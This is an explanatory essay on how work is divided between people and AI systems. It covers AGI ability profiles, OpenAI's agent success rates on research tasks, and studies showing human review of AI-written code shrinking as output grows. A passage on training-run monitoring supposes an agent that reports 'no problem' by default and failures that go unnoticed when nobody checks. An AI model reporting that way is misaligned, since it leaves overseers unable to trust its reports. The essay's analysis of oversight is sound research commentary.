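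Zinsli and colleagues propose designing the person's role before the interface. A team first studies how people do the work now. It then considers what the AI could do, and checks whether people would still use their knowledge regularly and learn from experience. If not, the team changes the division of work and checks again. Their example is an invented company that plans heating and ventilation systems. Having AI analyse all the project data fails the check, because planners would lose the knowledge they need to judge its results. In the version that passes, planners propose systems and the AI lists evidence for and against each one.

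The check covers whether people lose their skills over several years, which most of the experiments can't show because they last a single session. But the method doesn't measure how well the person and the AI perform together, and the example is fictional. A role could keep a doctor's knowledge fresh and still lead to more missed cases than letting the software decide.

A doctor in this role would name the likely causes of a patient's fever, and the software would give the evidence for and against each. This would keep the doctor thinking and might make wrong advice easier to spot. But if the doctor never thought of internal bleeding, the software would give no evidence about it. The hospital would have to let the software add causes, then check whether doctors still thought of their own first.

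## AI ability tests and workplace records

Whether a doctor or software should name the causes of a fever first depends partly on what each is good at. The Fitts list was a guide to such decisions, based on general knowledge of people and of the machines of 1951. Researchers now give AI systems the kinds of tests psychologists give people and compare the results for each ability. Companies have also begun to publish records of what their AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, can finish without help.

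### Ten abilities worth ten points each

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) defined artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To decide what to test, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which psychologists developed by applying factor analysis to more than a century of test results. Factor analysis identifies groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who remember stories well also remember lists well, a single ability may explain both.

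The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities such as movement and touch, and turned the rest into ten broad abilities worth 10 points each:

| Ability | An example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
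|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding a warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out a rule nobody has stated | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Updating a short list of numbers | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Remembering yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
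| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Noticing what is missing from a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, copying and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each ability's points are split among narrower tests. Retrieval, for example, has 6 points for fluency and 4 for not making things up. One question on the second part is how Napoleon won a South African campaign that never happened. Both models scored 0 out of 4 on that part. There is no fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available, so two graders may reach different totals.

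These scores are out of date. The *coevolution* paper, from November 2026, still used them, so a hospital that wanted a profile of a current model might have to run the tests itself.

A system's separate ability scores are more useful than its total. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 and still be unable to store new memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) questions the use of a simple average because high scores can hide a weakness like this. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and then takes a root, would reduce GPT-5's total to 0 because one of its scores is zero. The weights within each ability also matter. Planning is worth 1 point, the same as keeping a musical beat. That may be reasonable for a test meant to cover the whole mind, but planning matters far more on a hospital ward.

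### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) presents Google DeepMind's framework, which also has ten parts but a different list. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Speed is a separate measure because it also depends on hardware and network connections.

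Burnell and colleagues propose stricter testing than Hendrycks and colleagues did. The tasks would stay private so developers could not train a model on them. A large sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions, and a system's score would be the percentage of these people it outperformed.

The paper profiles only hypothetical systems. Much of the framework lacked good tests, especially for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a contest to build the missing tests.

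The gap in metacognition, which includes monitoring one's own thinking, is unfortunate for designers. Software that could detect when its diagnosis was doubtful could send only those patients to the doctor, who would then have a few hard cases to think about instead of a whole night's orders to approve.

### A Fitts list with measurements

A profile like this is close to a Fitts list based on measurements. It compares people and machines one ability at a time. It improves on the original by using tests of the machine, which anyone can repeat when a new model comes out. But the substitution objection applies just as much, because a profile of the software doesn't show how well a doctor will check the software's work.

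The profile also has no row for "diagnose sepsis". To assign a role from a profile, a designer would need to know which abilities the work draws on and how far strength in one makes up for weakness in another. Suppose the hospital used GPT-5's profile. The software can read yesterday's readings in the hospital's record, so a nurse may not need to keep track of how each patient was, despite the profile's score of 0 for storing memories. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they hide weaknesses. The warning is fair for someone measuring a mind, but the hospital mainly needs the information to be available when somebody has to decide.

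Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. This is closer to what a hospital would buy, but the score then measures the model and its tools together and may change when an engineer adds a search function.

Comparing AI systems with the general public is also a problem, because a system that reasons better than 99% of the public may still diagnose less well than a doctor. Hendrycks and colleagues also left out touch and movement, which account for much of what a nurse contributes at the bedside.

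Neither team claims its profile can assign roles. Hendrycks and colleagues write that their measurement does not directly predict automation. Burnell and colleagues say researchers still have to show how the faculties relate to real-world performance, and that testing a system in the actual workflow is "absolutely critical". They expect profiles to help explain failures, which seems a sensible use. If the software missed sepsis mainly in patients with very long records, a profile might help investigators decide whether to check its reading or its memory first.

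### Abilities found in people

A deeper objection to borrowing a theory of human abilities is that factor analysis finds patterns in how people differ from one another, and machines need not differ in the same ways. People who know many words tend to read well, partly because reading teaches words. Software acquires vocabulary and reading skill differently, so the two may not go together.

The method also can't detect an ability that everyone has to the same degree, because there are no differences to analyse. If every nurse knows that the patient in bed 7 this evening is the person who was there this morning, tests that separate good nurses from average ones will not reveal this ability, even though a machine could lack it.

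GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that would be very strange in a healthy adult. Such uneven abilities matter when dividing work between people and software. A hospital that hires a doctor with good exam results assumes the doctor will also remember that morning's instructions, but it can't assume the same of software with good test results.

Abilities may group together differently in machines than in people. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research in which many AI capabilities rose together as training computation increased. That looks a little like general intelligence, but it may only reflect how much developers spent on each model. Researchers would have to analyse differences among machines to find out which of their abilities belong together.

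*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) offers a partial defence. Psychologists had already settled the structure, so a developer can't quietly drop the abilities on which its model does badly. But the paper separates the human theory from the choices people later made for AI, such as how to adapt the tests and weight the scores. The evidence for the theory in people doesn't support those choices. The ten abilities are therefore a reasonable checklist for breadth, but they may not be the components of a machine's performance.

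### 79% and 25%

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates that the company's agents, working without human help, completed 79% of research tasks that involved monitoring training runs, in which a new model learns from data, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users. Success also depended on how long a task would take a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a 46% success rate in October for tasks of two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%.

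The gap between 79% and 25% would be hard to predict from a list of faculties. Monitoring and writing code both require reading, reasoning, memory and technical knowledge. Monitoring also requires sustained attention, and writing code also requires planning, but a score for each faculty wouldn't show how much that difference matters.

The gap might not reflect any difference in abilities, because the same level of ability can produce very different success rates on tasks of different lengths. Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and can't recover from a mistake. It will complete a 12-step task 78% of the time and a 69-step task 25% of the time. Real agents do recover from some mistakes, and the two kinds of work may not differ this much in length.

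The jobs may also differ in what counts as success. If most training runs go well, an agent that reports "no problem" will usually be right, whereas code succeeds only if it works. Cummings's rule fits the two figures better than a list of faculties does, though two figures are a very weak test of it. Comparing a run with known patterns is closer to following rules, and writing serving code is closer to reasoning from how a system works.

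The success rates also don't determine who should do the work. Suppose, as an invented example, that a task takes a person three hours, that the person can always tell whether the agent has succeeded, and that they must redo the whole task if it has failed. Handing the task over saves time if checking takes less than the success rate multiplied by three hours, which is 45 minutes at 25% and about 2 hours 20 minutes at 79%. The decision therefore depends partly on how easily people can notice failures. An agent that usually fails may still be worth using if its failures are obvious. Failures that go unnoticed may make even an agent with a 79% success rate dangerous, as when it overlooks a fault in a training run and nobody else is watching.

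The figures need some caution. OpenAI's earlier post *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) describes how an AI classifier judged the outcomes at the time, with uncertain ones left out. The rates also cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they will overstate what agents could do across the whole job if researchers keep back work they expect agents to fail at. If researchers hand over harder tasks as agents improve, the rates will understate the improvement.

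### The work that stays with OpenAI's researchers

The September post also says that the company's researchers still set priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

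Several teams had held office hours to help researchers troubleshoot their experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 until one team stopped holding them. The agents had become good at this kind of troubleshooting. In a comparison of abilities, that would count as a simple gain, but it might also mean that the experts hear less about recurring problems. The post gives no evidence either way.

By mid-August, the agents ran for a total of 3.1 working days for every working day of human labour. A growing number of researchers had at least four agents running at once. With that many running, a person can't follow everything each agent does and has to choose what to look at.

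### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to checking at another firm, a mid-sized software company, using the records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code that a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the program.

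Output per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month. They attributed roughly a 1.5-fold increase to developers' own use of AI, and could not determine how much of the rest came from AI. The company had generous budgets and many new projects, so they think other firms should expect smaller gains.

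The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. Reviewing changed as a result:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

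At the start, 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. If the volume and review figures cover the same period, those 100 grew to 310, and about 99 of them had no human review. People were reviewing more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number without human review had grown about ninefold. A large part of reviewing moved from people to machines, and volume seems to have driven this more than any judgment about who reviews better.

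Code quality did not clearly decline. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and in the one or two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem, and fewer people were checking the changes. A hospital that counted cancelled orders would have the same difficulty, because the count could fall either when the software improved or when doctors stopped reading the orders.

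Workplace records can't show how carefully someone reviewed a change they approved without comment. The company's logs would look the same whether the reviewer read the whole change and found nothing wrong or only glanced at the title.

### Supervising agents in public projects

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the contributor reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for those with traceable AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it.

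For people who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%. The agents cannot account for the whole difference from 80%, because the rate for these operators was already about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use. These operators may always have worked on projects with less review. The fall from 50% to below 30% is better evidence of a change in supervision.

A review rate also gives little information about the kind of attention reviewers give. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites earlier research finding that people reviewing AI-written changes often steer the agent instead of independently checking its code. Steering can improve the result, but it is a weaker safeguard than independent checking. For example, a doctor might tell the software "this looks like pneumonia, find the right drug" and then approve the drug without checking whether the patient has pneumonia.

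Reviewers also use AI. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. Most (89%) said they checked whether AI comments on the changes they reviewed were valid. Much of the supervision therefore consists of judging one AI system's assessment of another's work. If the AI ranks a faulty change as unimportant, the reviewer may never open it, just as nobody may look at a patient the sepsis software didn't flag.

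### Scientists with more to test

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists and analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini for *AI in Science*. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. Scientists often need a laboratory to test their ideas, whereas programmers can test a program by running it. Nearly half of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing, according to Gamble's interview with Codreanu, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026). They also reported spending substantial time checking AI output.

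Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to physical experiments and validation. This is plausible, because if AI doubles the number of promising hypotheses and a laboratory can test only as many as before, the backlog grows even though every scientist is working faster. But more than half of the scientists did not report a growing backlog, so this is a tendency rather than a general rule.

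The scientists can say reliably that they have more ideas waiting than last year. They are less likely to know how many hours AI has saved, because they would have to imagine doing the same week's work without it. He and colleagues cite early studies of code-completion tools that found little or no measurable benefit, even though developers believed the tools helped. Many of the people who wrote the survey also work for Google, which sells AI.

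Usage logs don't depend on people's memory, but they miss what people do outside the chat. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the work needed more expertise. This suggests that they concentrate their attention on harder work. They may have checked other answers at the bench or in a book, so the logs can't show how many they accepted unchecked.

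### From what people do to what they should do

These records all show people doing less of the first draft and more of the choosing, steering and checking, but they don't establish that this is the right division of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development", which describes the present arrangement. That could be true because people judge research ideas better than agents do, because the company wants somebody to be accountable, or because nobody has yet tried handing those decisions to agents, and each reason would justify a different design.

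When people stop doing some of their work, that doesn't show the work was unnecessary. Reviewers at He's company let automated reviewers take over much of the checking, but they may have done so only because they ran out of time. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can go through without human review, set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, and track the code that nobody reads any more. The division of work would then at least be a decision that somebody could defend or change.

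A hospital could also measure how well its doctors' approvals catch the software's errors. Suppose testing has shown that 2% of the software's orders are wrong. The hospital could take a random sample of several thousand orders that doctors approved without comment and have other doctors examine those patients' cases from the beginning. If about 2% of the approved orders are also wrong, the approvals are removing hardly any errors. The hospital could then give doctors more time and better information, move the check to the pharmacist, or drop it for low-risk drugs.
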